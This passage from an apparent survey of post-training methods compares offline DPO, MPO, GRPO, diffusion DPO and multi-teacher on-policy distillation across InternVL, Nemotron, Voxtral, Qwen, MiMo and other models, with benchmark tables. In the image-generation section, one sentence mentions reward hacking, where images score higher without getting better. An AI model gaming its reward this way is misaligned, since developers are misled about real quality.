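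Wang and colleagues also tried DPO and a range of related losses on M3CoT, a benchmark of reasoning about pictures in several subjects. Nearly all of them beat SFT, but without an SFT term as the generation loss, the models gained little or nothing from reasoning before they answered. With the term added, reasoning helped under every loss. One variant that updated the reference model every few steps did much worse with reasoning than without it, so the team recommends keeping the reference model frozen.

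### Pairs from wrong answers and hidden pictures

The training data, MMPR, contains about 3 million pairs in two groups. One group has 2.5 million pairs, built from questions with known answers. The team sampled several solutions from InternVL2 models, chose one that reached the right answer, and rejected one that reached a wrong answer or stated no clear answer. It left general questions about photographs out of this group because the reference answer is often a single word, and a program could mark a correct full sentence as wrong.

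In this group, the rejected answers average 351 tokens and the chosen ones 300, so the pairs don't contain the usual bias towards long answers.

The other 750,000 pairs have no known answer. For these, the team took an answer the model had written with the picture, cut it in half, and had the model finish it again without the picture. The original became the chosen answer and the new version the rejected one. In one example, the question is where a woman in a photograph is. Both answers begin by placing her in a public park with grass, trees and benches. The original then describes the bench's decorative back, while the rejected version reasons that a private garden would be less likely to have a communal bench.

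Both answers share their first half, so that half cancels in the DPO term, as the shared reasoning did when DPO taught a model to speak like a fictional character. The earlier formula for pairs from two different models also applies, with the sighted and the blind model as the two teachers. The reward that best fits such pairs is

$$\ln\frac{p(y \mid x, \text{image})}{p(y \mid x)},$$

where $y$ is the second half of the answer and $x$ stands for the question and the shared first half. The reward is high for text that the picture makes more likely, and low for text the model would write out of habit without looking.

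Wang and colleagues tested this second method against four others, using the same prompts and chosen answers but different rejected ones. Before preference training, 18.4% of InternVL2-8B's answers on the Object HalBench benchmark mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. The blind completions cut this to 7.6%. RLAIF-V, which splits answers into single claims and checks each one, reached 7.3% but used almost twice as many tokens per pair. The other three methods reached 9.1% to 10.5%. Wang and colleagues think that rejected answers made from corrupted images are too poor to teach the model much, because models rarely see such images in training.

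The next experiment compared MPO with SFT on the chosen answers alone. All the scores are for answers with step-by-step reasoning:

| Training of InternVL2-8B | M3CoT | MathVista | POPE (absent objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 56.8 | 82.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 67.8 | 64.2 | 84.0 |
| MPO | 79.2 | 67.0 | 88.1 |

The M3CoT gain probably overstates the general improvement, since MMPR includes questions from M3CoT's training data. This overlap doesn't explain the lead over SFT, which used the same questions and chosen answers. SFT accounts for most of the gain on MathVista, while the contrast with the rejected answers accounts for most of the gain on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image.

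MPO also raised the average over 13 text-only benchmarks from 62.1 to 63.0, although MMPR contains no text-only questions. One of the larger gains was in following precise instructions, from 52.3 to 56.4. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to the rejected answers that ignored the required format.

### MPO as the last stage of InternVL3

In *InternVL3*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used MPO as the final training stage for a family of seven models. This stage used about 300,000 samples, compared with 21.7 million for SFT. Three of the models, with 8, 38 and 78 billion parameters, generated the answers, and all seven trained on the same data. The team therefore didn't need to generate separate answers for each model, which online training would have required.

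The table compares six of the models before and after MPO. The average covers seven image-reasoning benchmarks, including MathVista and MMMU, which has questions from many academic subjects.

| Model | Average: SFT | MPO | MathVista: SFT | MPO | MMMU: SFT | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 25.1 | 47.2 | 45.8 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 2B | 30.7 | 32.4 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 49.1 | 48.6 |
| 8B | 41.4 | 44.3 | 67.4 | 71.6 | 61.9 | 62.7 |
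| 14B | 46.2 | 49.9 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| 38B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 75.1 | 69.3 | 70.1 |
| 78B | 50.5 | 54.6 | 74.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.2 |

The larger models gained most, and the two smallest got worse on MathVista. MMMU scores hardly changed at any model size, which would make sense if this stage improves reasoning but adds little knowledge.

Zhu and colleagues note that the MPO data is a subset of the SFT data, and conclude that most of the improvement comes from the algorithm. But the sampled answers were new, and the smaller models could learn from the larger models' answers. The 78-billion-parameter model is better evidence for the algorithm's effect, because it gained 4.1 points without a stronger InternVL3 model to learn from.

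InternVL3's MPO stage came last and used little data, so it passes the first test for a finishing step and probably the second. It fails the third because it raised scores on mathematics problems by several points.

### An online stage after the offline one

Four months later, MPO was no longer the last training stage in *InternVL3.5*. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran it on about 200,000 pairs and then added online reinforcement learning with group sequence policy optimization (GSPO). GSPO is a relative of GRPO that uses one ratio for the whole answer, instead of one per token, to correct for changes in the model since the answer was sampled.

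The team also used the stored answers from the offline stage to estimate how often the model got each question right, and kept questions with a success rate between 20% and 80% for the online stage. Olmo 3's developers had to generate new answers for a similar filter. With some newer datasets added, the online stage had about 70,000 questions.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team measured what each stage cost and what it added to the average over the same seven benchmarks:

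| Training after SFT | GPU-hours | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | 300 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one pass | 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two passes | 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | 5,800 | 60.3 |

MPO produced almost three quarters of the gain from one pass of GSPO with about a twentieth of the computation. One pass of GSPO added 3.7 points to the SFT model and 4.0 points to the MPO model, so the offline MPO stage was still useful when online GSPO followed it. A second pass of GSPO took 5,500 GPU-hours and added 0.9 points, while running MPO before GSPO took 300 GPU-hours and added 3.0 points.

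The 300 hours probably don't include generating the answers, which came from an existing dataset. The comparison also covers only one model size, and the team doesn't report how much results vary between runs. But the finding is consistent with Olmo 3 Think, where DPO before reinforcement learning also beat reinforcement learning alone.

The team ran both stages at eight sizes, from 1 to 241 billion parameters. MPO added between 1.7 and 3.7 points and GSPO between 2.9 and 9.6. GSPO contributed more at every size except 30 billion, but at five of the eight sizes it lowered the logic-puzzle score after MPO had raised it.

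Wang and colleagues also argue that a better starting model makes online training more stable and less sensitive to the choice of algorithm. They base this on what they observed during training and give no measurements of stability.

### NVIDIA's version

NVIDIA's multimodal Nemotron 3 model, released in April 2026, went through a single offline stage that combined DPO with BCO, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*. Lambert describes such a stage when he lists Nemotron 3 among the recent users of DPO, but he gives the date as December 2025 and says that a generative reward model scored the data. NVIDIA's paper describes labels based on whether an answer was correct, so he may have meant another Nemotron 3 model.

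NVIDIA calls the method MPO but names only the preference and quality losses, not the generation loss, which was very important in the InternVL2 experiments. The team sampled answers to visual questions and labelled the correct ones positive and the others negative.

This is the first of five stages after SFT. The other four use online reinforcement learning, first on text, then on images, then on a mixture of images, video, audio and text, and finally on text again. Programs compute many of the rewards. When the model has to click on part of a screen, the reward shrinks smoothly with the distance from the target. When it transcribes speech, the reward is 1 minus the share of words it gets wrong.

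The online stages also train the model directly not to invent details, which preference pairs used to do. NVIDIA added about 4,000 prompts that have no answer or whose text doesn't match the picture, to train the model to say when it can't tell. NVIDIA doesn't report scores between the stages, so the effect of MPO on this model is unknown.

Apertus 1.5 is also multimodal, but Xu and colleagues used only text prompts in its DPO stages, whereas InternVL's training included preference pairs to correct mistakes about pictures.

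### Models that listen

Mistral tested offline and online DPO on the two sizes of its speech model, which takes in audio and answers in text. According to *Voxtral* (2025), both methods improved the answers, and online DPO was more effective.

In the online version, the current model writes two answers to each spoken prompt, and a reward model ranks them. The reward model can't process audio, so Mistral gives it a transcript instead of the recording. The reward model can judge whether an answer is accurate and well written, but not whether it suits a sarcastic tone or background noise. Mistral could reuse the sampling and scoring system it had built for its reasoning model Magistral, which removed one of the main reasons for training offline.

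Alibaba's newer speech models rely on distillation for a similar purpose. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages of post-training for the Thinker, the part of the model that works out the answer. In the first stage, Alibaba trains separate specialist models, including ones for vision and audio, and distils them into one.

The second stage uses on-policy distillation because the model answers a typed question better than the same question spoken aloud. The training brings its answers to spoken questions closer to what it would write for typed ones. Distillation gives the model a target for each token, based on its own better behaviour with typed questions, whereas a preference pair would only rank a good answer above a worse one.

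### DPO without a likelihood

DPO needs the probability of each answer, which is easy to calculate for text. But many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Countless different sequences of noisy intermediate images could lead to the same picture, and calculating its exact probability would require adding up the probabilities of all of them.

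Wallace and colleagues found a way around this with Diffusion-DPO, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, presents as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning with fresh samples. It makes three changes:

1. It compares whole denoising paths instead of finished images. The log-ratio of a path is a sum over its steps, much as that of a text is a sum over tokens.
2. It takes the average over paths outside the function $-\log\sigma$. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the result can only be equal to or larger than the original loss. Training then minimizes an upper bound, and can do so one randomly chosen step at a time.
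3. It replaces the log-probability of a step with an error that is easy to measure. Training adds known noise $\epsilon$ to an image, has the model predict that noise, and takes the squared difference.

Let $x_t$ be an image $x$ with the noise of step $t$ added, and let $E(x)$ compare the errors of the model and the frozen reference:

$$E(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2.$$

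A negative value means that the model has become better than the reference at recovering this image. With the notation of *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), the loss for the preferred image $x_+$ and the other image $x_-$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,T\,\omega_t\,\big[E(x_+) - E(x_-)\big]\Big),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\omega_t$ a weight for the chosen step.

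Suppose the constants multiply to 10 and the reference model has an error of 0.50 on both images. If training lowers the model's error to 0.48 on the preferred image and raises it to 0.55 on the other, the bracket is $-0.02 - 0.05 = -0.07$. The margin is 0.7 and the loss is 0.40, as in the first section's text example. If the errors instead rise to 0.53 and 0.60, the loss is still 0.40, even though the model has become worse at recovering both images. The image version of DPO therefore also allows a form of likelihood displacement.

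Direct preference optimization takes much less computation than generating new images and scoring them with a reward model. For each pair of images, the model and the reference model each make one prediction per image, four in all. A 50-step sampler needs 50 predictions to generate one image, before any scoring.

With this approximation, the loss applies people's preferences between finished pictures at every denoising step, including early ones when the image is mostly noise. But the preferred picture might be better because of a detail that appears only near the end. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes methods that use separate preferences for different steps, as well as D3PO, which takes the noisy intermediate images from the model's own denoising instead of adding noise to finished pictures.

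### Generated speech

The same idea works for speech. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a Mistral text-to-speech model that can imitate a voice from a sample. The model represents speech as semantic and acoustic tokens. Mistral applies the ordinary DPO loss to the semantic tokens. The acoustic tokens need a loss like the one for images, because the model produces them by flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns to move random noise towards the desired output.

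The two losses have equal weight, but $\beta$ is 0.1 for the semantic tokens and 0.5 for the acoustic ones because training is sensitive to the acoustic loss. The model and its reference always receive the same noise and time step, because different random draws could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in ability. Dividing by the length of the chosen answer made training unstable, although similar averaging had worked for text models from Thomson Reuters, Liquid AI and the Apertus team.

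Another Mistral model generated the texts for the training data by continuing or replying to the transcript of a voice sample in a random persona. The speech model then converted these texts to audio, and Mistral selected among the outputs. The aims were fewer wrong words and a closer match to the speaker. Training lasted one epoch and included the original pretraining loss on high-quality recordings, because longer training on synthetic data made the voice more robotic.

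Software can measure both the clarity of generated speech, by transcribing it, and its similarity to the speaker's voice, by comparing the two. Mistral could therefore have used these measurements as rewards in online training, as NVIDIA does with transcription errors. But neither measurement necessarily detects a robotic voice, so a model trained on them for long might produce clear, recognizable speech that is unpleasant to listen to.

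### Dividing the work between DPO and GRPO

Alibaba uses both DPO and GRPO to train its image generator. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the model first goes through SFT on images that people selected for being clear, detailed, bright and realistic. Most of the preference training then uses DPO, because it needs less computation and scales well with stored data. GRPO, an online method, follows on a small scale for fine adjustments.

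*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compared DPO with GRPO, using the same prompts and reward models. For DPO, the researchers generated as many images per prompt as GRPO had in each group, then built pairs from them. DPO did better by an average of 11.5% on T2I-CompBench, the benchmark closest to the training data. GRPO did better on GenEval, which tested how well the training carried over to other kinds of prompt. A developer who knows what users will ask for might therefore prefer DPO, while GRPO is better suited to a general image generator.

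GRPO had to be adapted to train flow-matching models, because it compares several different images for one prompt and these models normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture. Flow-GRPO adds randomness to that path, which makes the samples more varied. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) describes this method and DanceGRPO, which applies GRPO to both image and video generators. The paper also names two remaining problems, unstable training and reward hacking, in which the images score higher without getting better.

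By May 2026, this line of research had expanded to image editing and models that reason before they draw, according to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026). Pref-GRPO, one of the methods it describes, brings comparison back into online training by basing the reward on which of two new images is better, rather than scoring each image separately. This makes training more stable.

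## What online training and distillation do better

Developers of image and speech models often kept DPO and moved only part of the training online. Among developers of text models, the laboratories with the most compute have gone further, and their published recipes for 2026 rarely mention DPO. They simultaneously changed the age of the training data, the loss, and the way one model acquires many skills, so experiments that vary one of these at a time show more clearly what was wrong with offline DPO.

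### What a fixed dataset can't correct

The DPO gradient is computed from only the two answers in each pair. Any other answer becomes more or less likely as a side effect. If the pairs came from the model itself, this matters little at first. But training changes the model, and it starts to give answers that nobody has compared. Some may have faults that none of the rejected answers has, so no pair trains the model to avoid them.

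The rejected answers also go out of date. Once the model has stopped giving an answer, lowering that answer's probability further achieves little and can do harm through likelihood displacement.

Online training avoids both problems by scoring the model's current answers, which is probably how it removed most of Apertus's degenerate answers. Lambert argues more generally that the coverage of the dataset limits DPO and gives it a slightly lower performance ceiling.

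### The same loss with fresher answers

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how much this hurts performance by keeping the DPO loss and changing only how often the model that writes the answers receives new weights. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The offline runs also used that model's own answers, so their data was outdated but did not come from unfamiliar models.

For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. The team paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one and skipped any problem whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. For open-ended requests, the team took 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, scored the answers with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. The table combines results from separate models for the two kinds of task. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

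| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
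| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and about a quarter of its gain on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval share depends on the judge. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, offline DPO raised the score from 27.3 to 53.2 and online DPO raised it to 83.1, so offline training achieved almost half the gain.

In the semi-online runs, the model that generated answers received new weights only at intervals. In mathematics, updating it every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step, and the differences among the semi-online, online and GRPO runs were mostly within the margin of error. On open-ended requests, training was too unstable with an interval of 100 steps, but intervals of 5 or 10 steps came close to online training. A developer can therefore generate answers for many steps at once, in parallel, with little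 loss in performance.

Repetition, as well as age, may have been a problem with the offline chat data. The model went through all 1,000 prompts in about 32 steps, and the runs lasted up to 1,500 steps. The offline run presumably repeated the same pairs dozens of times, while the online runs got new answers on each pass. A larger offline dataset might have narrowed the gap. The reward model also favoured long answers, and answers grew longer in the online and semi-online runs, although the team chose its checkpoints with a correction for length.

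The comparison doesn't cover the kind of pairs that Olmo 3 Think learned from, either. A model's own old answers contain nothing that it couldn't already write, whereas answers from a stronger model can teach it something new. The experiment shows that fresh answers from the model itself are better than stale ones, but not that they would beat a good set of pairs from other models.

### When GRPO and DPO become the same update

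Lanchantin and colleagues found hardly any difference between online DPO and GRPO, and the gradients help to explain why. Suppose the model writes $K$ answers to a prompt, of which $m$ are right and $n$ are wrong. Many versions of GRPO subtract the average reward and then divide by the standard deviation. Each right answer then has a weight of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{m/n}$. Averaged over the group, the update is

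$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big[\bar g_{\text{right}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big],$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the answers' log-probabilities. With two right answers out of eight, the factor in front is 0.43. With four out of eight, it is 0.5, and with eight out of eight, it is zero.

The bracket has the same form in the DPO gradient, but with one good answer and one bad answer in place of the two averages. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods differ only in the positive weights they give to such pairs. Its proof assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and ignores clipping, a limit GRPO normally places on each update. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO as a contrast between every right answer and every wrong one.

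How each method weights its training examples still matters over a long run. DPO gives a pair less weight as the model comes to favor the chosen answer more strongly than the reference model does, while GRPO reduces a prompt's weight as its sampled answers become nearly all correct or all incorrect.

With two samples, even this difference can disappear. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the factor in GRPO is $\sqrt{1}/2 = 0.5$. In online DPO, if the reference is updated to match the current model, every margin is zero and the weight is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The two updates are then identical except for the constant $\beta$.

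Two samples also seem to be enough in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes the paper *It Takes Two*, in which GRPO with two answers per prompt matched or beat GRPO with sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks. This is surprising because small groups more often teach the model nothing. On a problem that the model solves one time in ten, two answers include one right and one wrong only 18% of the time, while sixteen answers include both kinds 81% of the time. But sixteen answers can also be split into pairs across eight different problems, which at that success rate yields an average of 1.4 useful pairs.

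Some weaknesses come from the DPO loss itself. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training diverge suddenly, and had to change an optimizer setting to make it more stable. In mathematics, keeping the reference model frozen made it more likely that answers would become very short and scores would drop. The InternVL team, by contrast, had found that updating the reference model did harm in offline training. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one didn't help, nor did adding the GRPO loss or an SFT term to DPO. The SFT term probably didn't help because the chosen answers weren't losing much probability in the first place.

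*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) adds DPO to GRPO because GRPO gets no training signal from problems the model never solves. The chosen answers were 128 worked solutions, and the rejected ones were the current model's own attempts at the same problems. GRPO ran alongside on thousands of other problems that had only final answers. The DPO gradient has two parts: weighted SFT on the expert solution, and reinforcement learning with a negative reward on the model's attempt. Both shrink as the model learns the preference, which reduces overfitting to so few examples. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method beat others given the same 128 solutions and matched the results those methods got with the full dataset.

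Most of offline DPO's disadvantage in these experiments therefore comes from stale data, not from the loss. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and nobody has published an equally careful comparison for very large models or for agents that work for hours.

A laboratory that already generates fresh answers has less reason to choose DPO. GRPO can use any numerical reward directly, without turning it into preference pairs. Cost also matters less to the leading laboratories. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% to 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

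### Teaching one model many skills

Training that improves a model's score on one task can lower its score on another. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on open-ended requests, the Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on open-ended requests and mathematics together avoided this drop, with scores of 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Training on them in sequence avoided it only when mathematics came second, which gave 54.7 on Math500 and 71.9 on AlpacaEval. The reverse order gave 33.3 and 78.8.

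Mixing tasks in reinforcement learning gets harder as their number grows. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a first stage of reinforcement learning that covered tasks ranging from office work to safety. There were so many that each contributed only a few samples to a batch, and NVIDIA found it increasingly difficult to balance them. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports the same problem. Both teams turned to multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which trains the skills separately and then combines them.

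Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, set out the procedure that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash:

1. SFT produces one general checkpoint.
2. Copies of it become specialists, each through the kind of reinforcement learning that suits its subject. Their weights are then frozen.
3. Another copy, the student, receives a prompt from one of these subjects and writes its own answer.
4. The specialist in that subject reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
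5. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's, and the process repeats with new prompts.

The loss is the reverse KL divergence between the student $\pi$ and the specialist $\pi_T$ at every token. "Reverse" means that the average runs over what the student writes and not over what the specialist would write. In practice, each token $y_t$ gets the score

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi(y_t),$$

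and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the specialist gives it 0.8, the score is $\log 1.6 = 0.47$. If the specialist gives it 0.05, the score is $\log 0.1 = -2.3$, and the student learns to avoid the token in that place.

The specialist's scores provide far more information than a preference pair. From a pair of 1,000-token answers, DPO gets one judgment and no indication of which tokens made the difference. GRPO gets one reward per answer. The specialist scores all 1,000 tokens, and because the student wrote them, the scores apply to mistakes it currently makes. One answer per prompt is enough, since the method doesn't compare answers within a group. Ma and colleagues ran the scoring while the student was writing other answers, so it added almost no time.

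KMed-31B's version is more closely related to DPO. It scores each token by the difference in log-probability between the specialist and the model that the specialist started from, which is the log-ratio behind DPO's implicit reward. The developers also penalize distance from a reference model, so the student's training objective is much the same as the one DPO optimizes in theory, but it uses new answers generated during training.

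### How much better distillation is

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of combining skills, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and three specialists. In the table below, each of the first two columns is the average of two benchmarks. The last column is the share of the specialists' improvement over SFT that each method reproduced, averaged over the three subjects.

| Method | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Software engineering | Share of gain |
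|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Three separate specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| RL on all subjects together | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| RL on one subject after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 33% |
| Adding their task vectors | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
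| MOPD | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

MOPD did best overall, but it beat mixed reinforcement learning by only 0.2 points in mathematics and 1.6 points in software engineering. The software engineering lead amounts to 8 tasks out of 500, and each model tried each task only once. MOPD learned faster, reaching the specialists' level in software engineering after about 30,000 answers, while mixed training took 150,000 to 180,000 to get close. The 30,000 figure leaves out the 150,000 or more answers used to train each specialist, so the whole process may not take less compute.

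The organizational benefits may matter more to a large laboratory. Separate teams can train their specialists at the same time with different settings, and if one run fails, the others continue. None of the methods in the comparison had a DPO stage, so the results don't show whether adding one would have helped.

MOPD also limits which models can serve as the teacher. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model, the student's average on the two contests fell to 48.6, below its starting score. With a variant of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the average fell below 1. The larger model's token probabilities were too different from the student's; the initial KL divergence was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist.

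DPO has no such restriction, because it needs only the text of the answers. Olmo 3 Think could learn from Qwen models with a different origin and tokenizer. A developer that can't train its own specialists, or can get only text from a better model, still has a reason to use preference pairs.

### From MiMo-V2-Flash to the other 2026 models

Xiaomi introduced the method in January 2026. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for the 309-billion-parameter model before and after distillation:

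| Benchmark | Before | Best teacher | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | the student itself | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | the student itself | 86.2 |

Distillation transferred nearly everything in mathematics and software engineering but only a third of the gain in web research.

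NVIDIA adopted the method in March for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), together with reinforcement learning on one subject after another. DeepSeek used it for V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, after training specialist models with SFT and GRPO. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, also started from specialists, but according to Lambert and Timbers, it combined them in an older way, with SFT on the specialists' answers followed by a mixed run of GRPO.

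NVIDIA ran two rounds of distillation for Nemotron 3 Ultra. After the first, it trained new specialists from the improved student and distilled again. Where it had no specialist, it used an earlier version of the student as the teacher. Ma and colleagues also tried a second round, which raised the student's share of the original specialists' gain from 94% to 99%.

The recipes differ on whether to keep the ordinary rewards. Xiaomi adds them to the specialists' scores by default. *Motif 3* (2026), which uses six specialists, leaves the rewards out, as does Upstage's recipe for Solar Open 2. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the specialists had already learned from those rewards, and Upstage accepted that the student would probably not surpass its teachers without them.

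*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026) describes MOPD as a common approach but questions whether it needs the reverse KL loss. Even models in the same family don't all use MOPD. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports using it to train Super but not Lightning. During Super's MOPD training, some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined.

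Other laboratories didn't use MOPD. As Lambert and Timbers describe it, GLM-5 went through SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, and then on general tasks. Kimi K2.5 had SFT on text, followed by reinforcement learning on text and images together. Microsoft trained three specialist models for MAI-Thinking-1, combined them through SFT on their answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning. None of these outlines includes DPO either, so the move to MOPD doesn't fully explain DPO's absence from the best-known recipes.

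### What is left for a preference stage

These models still have to learn what people prefer, and in MOPD recipes they can learn it from the specialists. Upstage used DPO as the last training stage for its first Solar Open model. For Solar Open 2, it trained twelve specialists with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and it doesn't mention a DPO stage. Four of the specialists cover instruction following, human preference, safety and knowing when not to answer. The new model did far better on nearly every benchmark, but it is also more than twice as large and had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the change in method.

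Nemotron 3.5 Super likewise has an alignment specialist, which supplied 30% of the distillation, more than any other teacher. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA also used preferences earlier, during SFT. It sampled several chat answers from another model, selected the best with a reward model, and trained on that one. Xiaomi used a judge model to grade answers for helpfulness and safety against detailed criteria, then used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

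DPO could train such a specialist. The student needs only the specialist's token probabilities, however the specialist was trained, and Ma and colleagues recommend that each team choose its own training method. A specialist trained with DPO from the shared checkpoint would probably also stay close enough to the student, since DPO measures every change from that checkpoint. But the published descriptions of these specialists name SFT and reinforcement learning, not DPO.

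A short preference stage could also follow distillation. MiMo-V2-Flash lost 3.9 points in creative writing, where the student was its own teacher and so had no training signal to write better. Preference pairs suit that kind of task, though a teacher specialized in writing would too. The loss may be partly noise, because the score on hard prompts rose by 4.1 points when the student was also its own teacher.

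### Lambert's assessment

Lambert helped develop both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, which makes his view of DPO's limits more interesting than an outsider's. He hypothesizes that such a simple method comes up so rarely at the frontier because it leads to a solid model but not the best one, because most laboratories can use methods with higher peak performance, and because it may do less in cleaner recipes than in ones like Olmo's. He calls recipes like Olmo's "wonky" and associates them with a model that has an uneven, "spikier" distribution.

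The experiments with stale and fresh answers support the claim about peak performance when DPO is the only method used after SFT. They are weaker evidence against using DPO as one stage among several. In Olmo 3's ablation, DPO before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone, and InternVL3.5 gained more from a small offline stage than from a second pass of online training. Neither team tested whether that advantage would hold in a much longer online run, which the best-resourced laboratories can afford.

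The evidence on cleaner recipes is mixed. In the delta learning experiments, pairs from weak models helped Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint far more than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already finished training. This fits Lambert's idea, although a finished model also has less left to gain. But InternVL3.5's offline answers came from an existing dataset built with the team's own family of models, and the offline stage still helped at all eight sizes. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs used only one model's answers and still raised every score, though by less than online training did.

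A direct test would take a recipe like MiMo-V2-Flash's, add DPO before or after distillation, and compare the results. No laboratory has published one.

### What the laboratories don't disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full training recipes for their leading models, so outsiders can't see which losses they use, in what order, on what data, or how they train any specialists. In November 2026, Lambert listed the latest GPT models among those trained with MOPD, but gave no source in his slides. Even if he is right, we still wouldn't know whether OpenAI uses preference pairs to train the teachers.

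Reports on open models have gaps too. Upstage names all four stages of Solar Open 2's post-training but leaves out the data for the first two. DeepSeek's short description of V4 covers all of post-training in one sentence. An outline in a survey is even shorter and can easily omit a brief preference stage.

If a report doesn't mention DPO, that is stronger evidence that the model was trained without it when the report describes every stage in detail, as Xiaomi's does for MiMo-V2-Flash. It is weak evidence about the developer's other models. NVIDIA describes training Nemotron 3 Ultra with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then distillation, without DPO, but two months earlier it had released a smaller multimodal model in the same family whose training included an offline preference stage.
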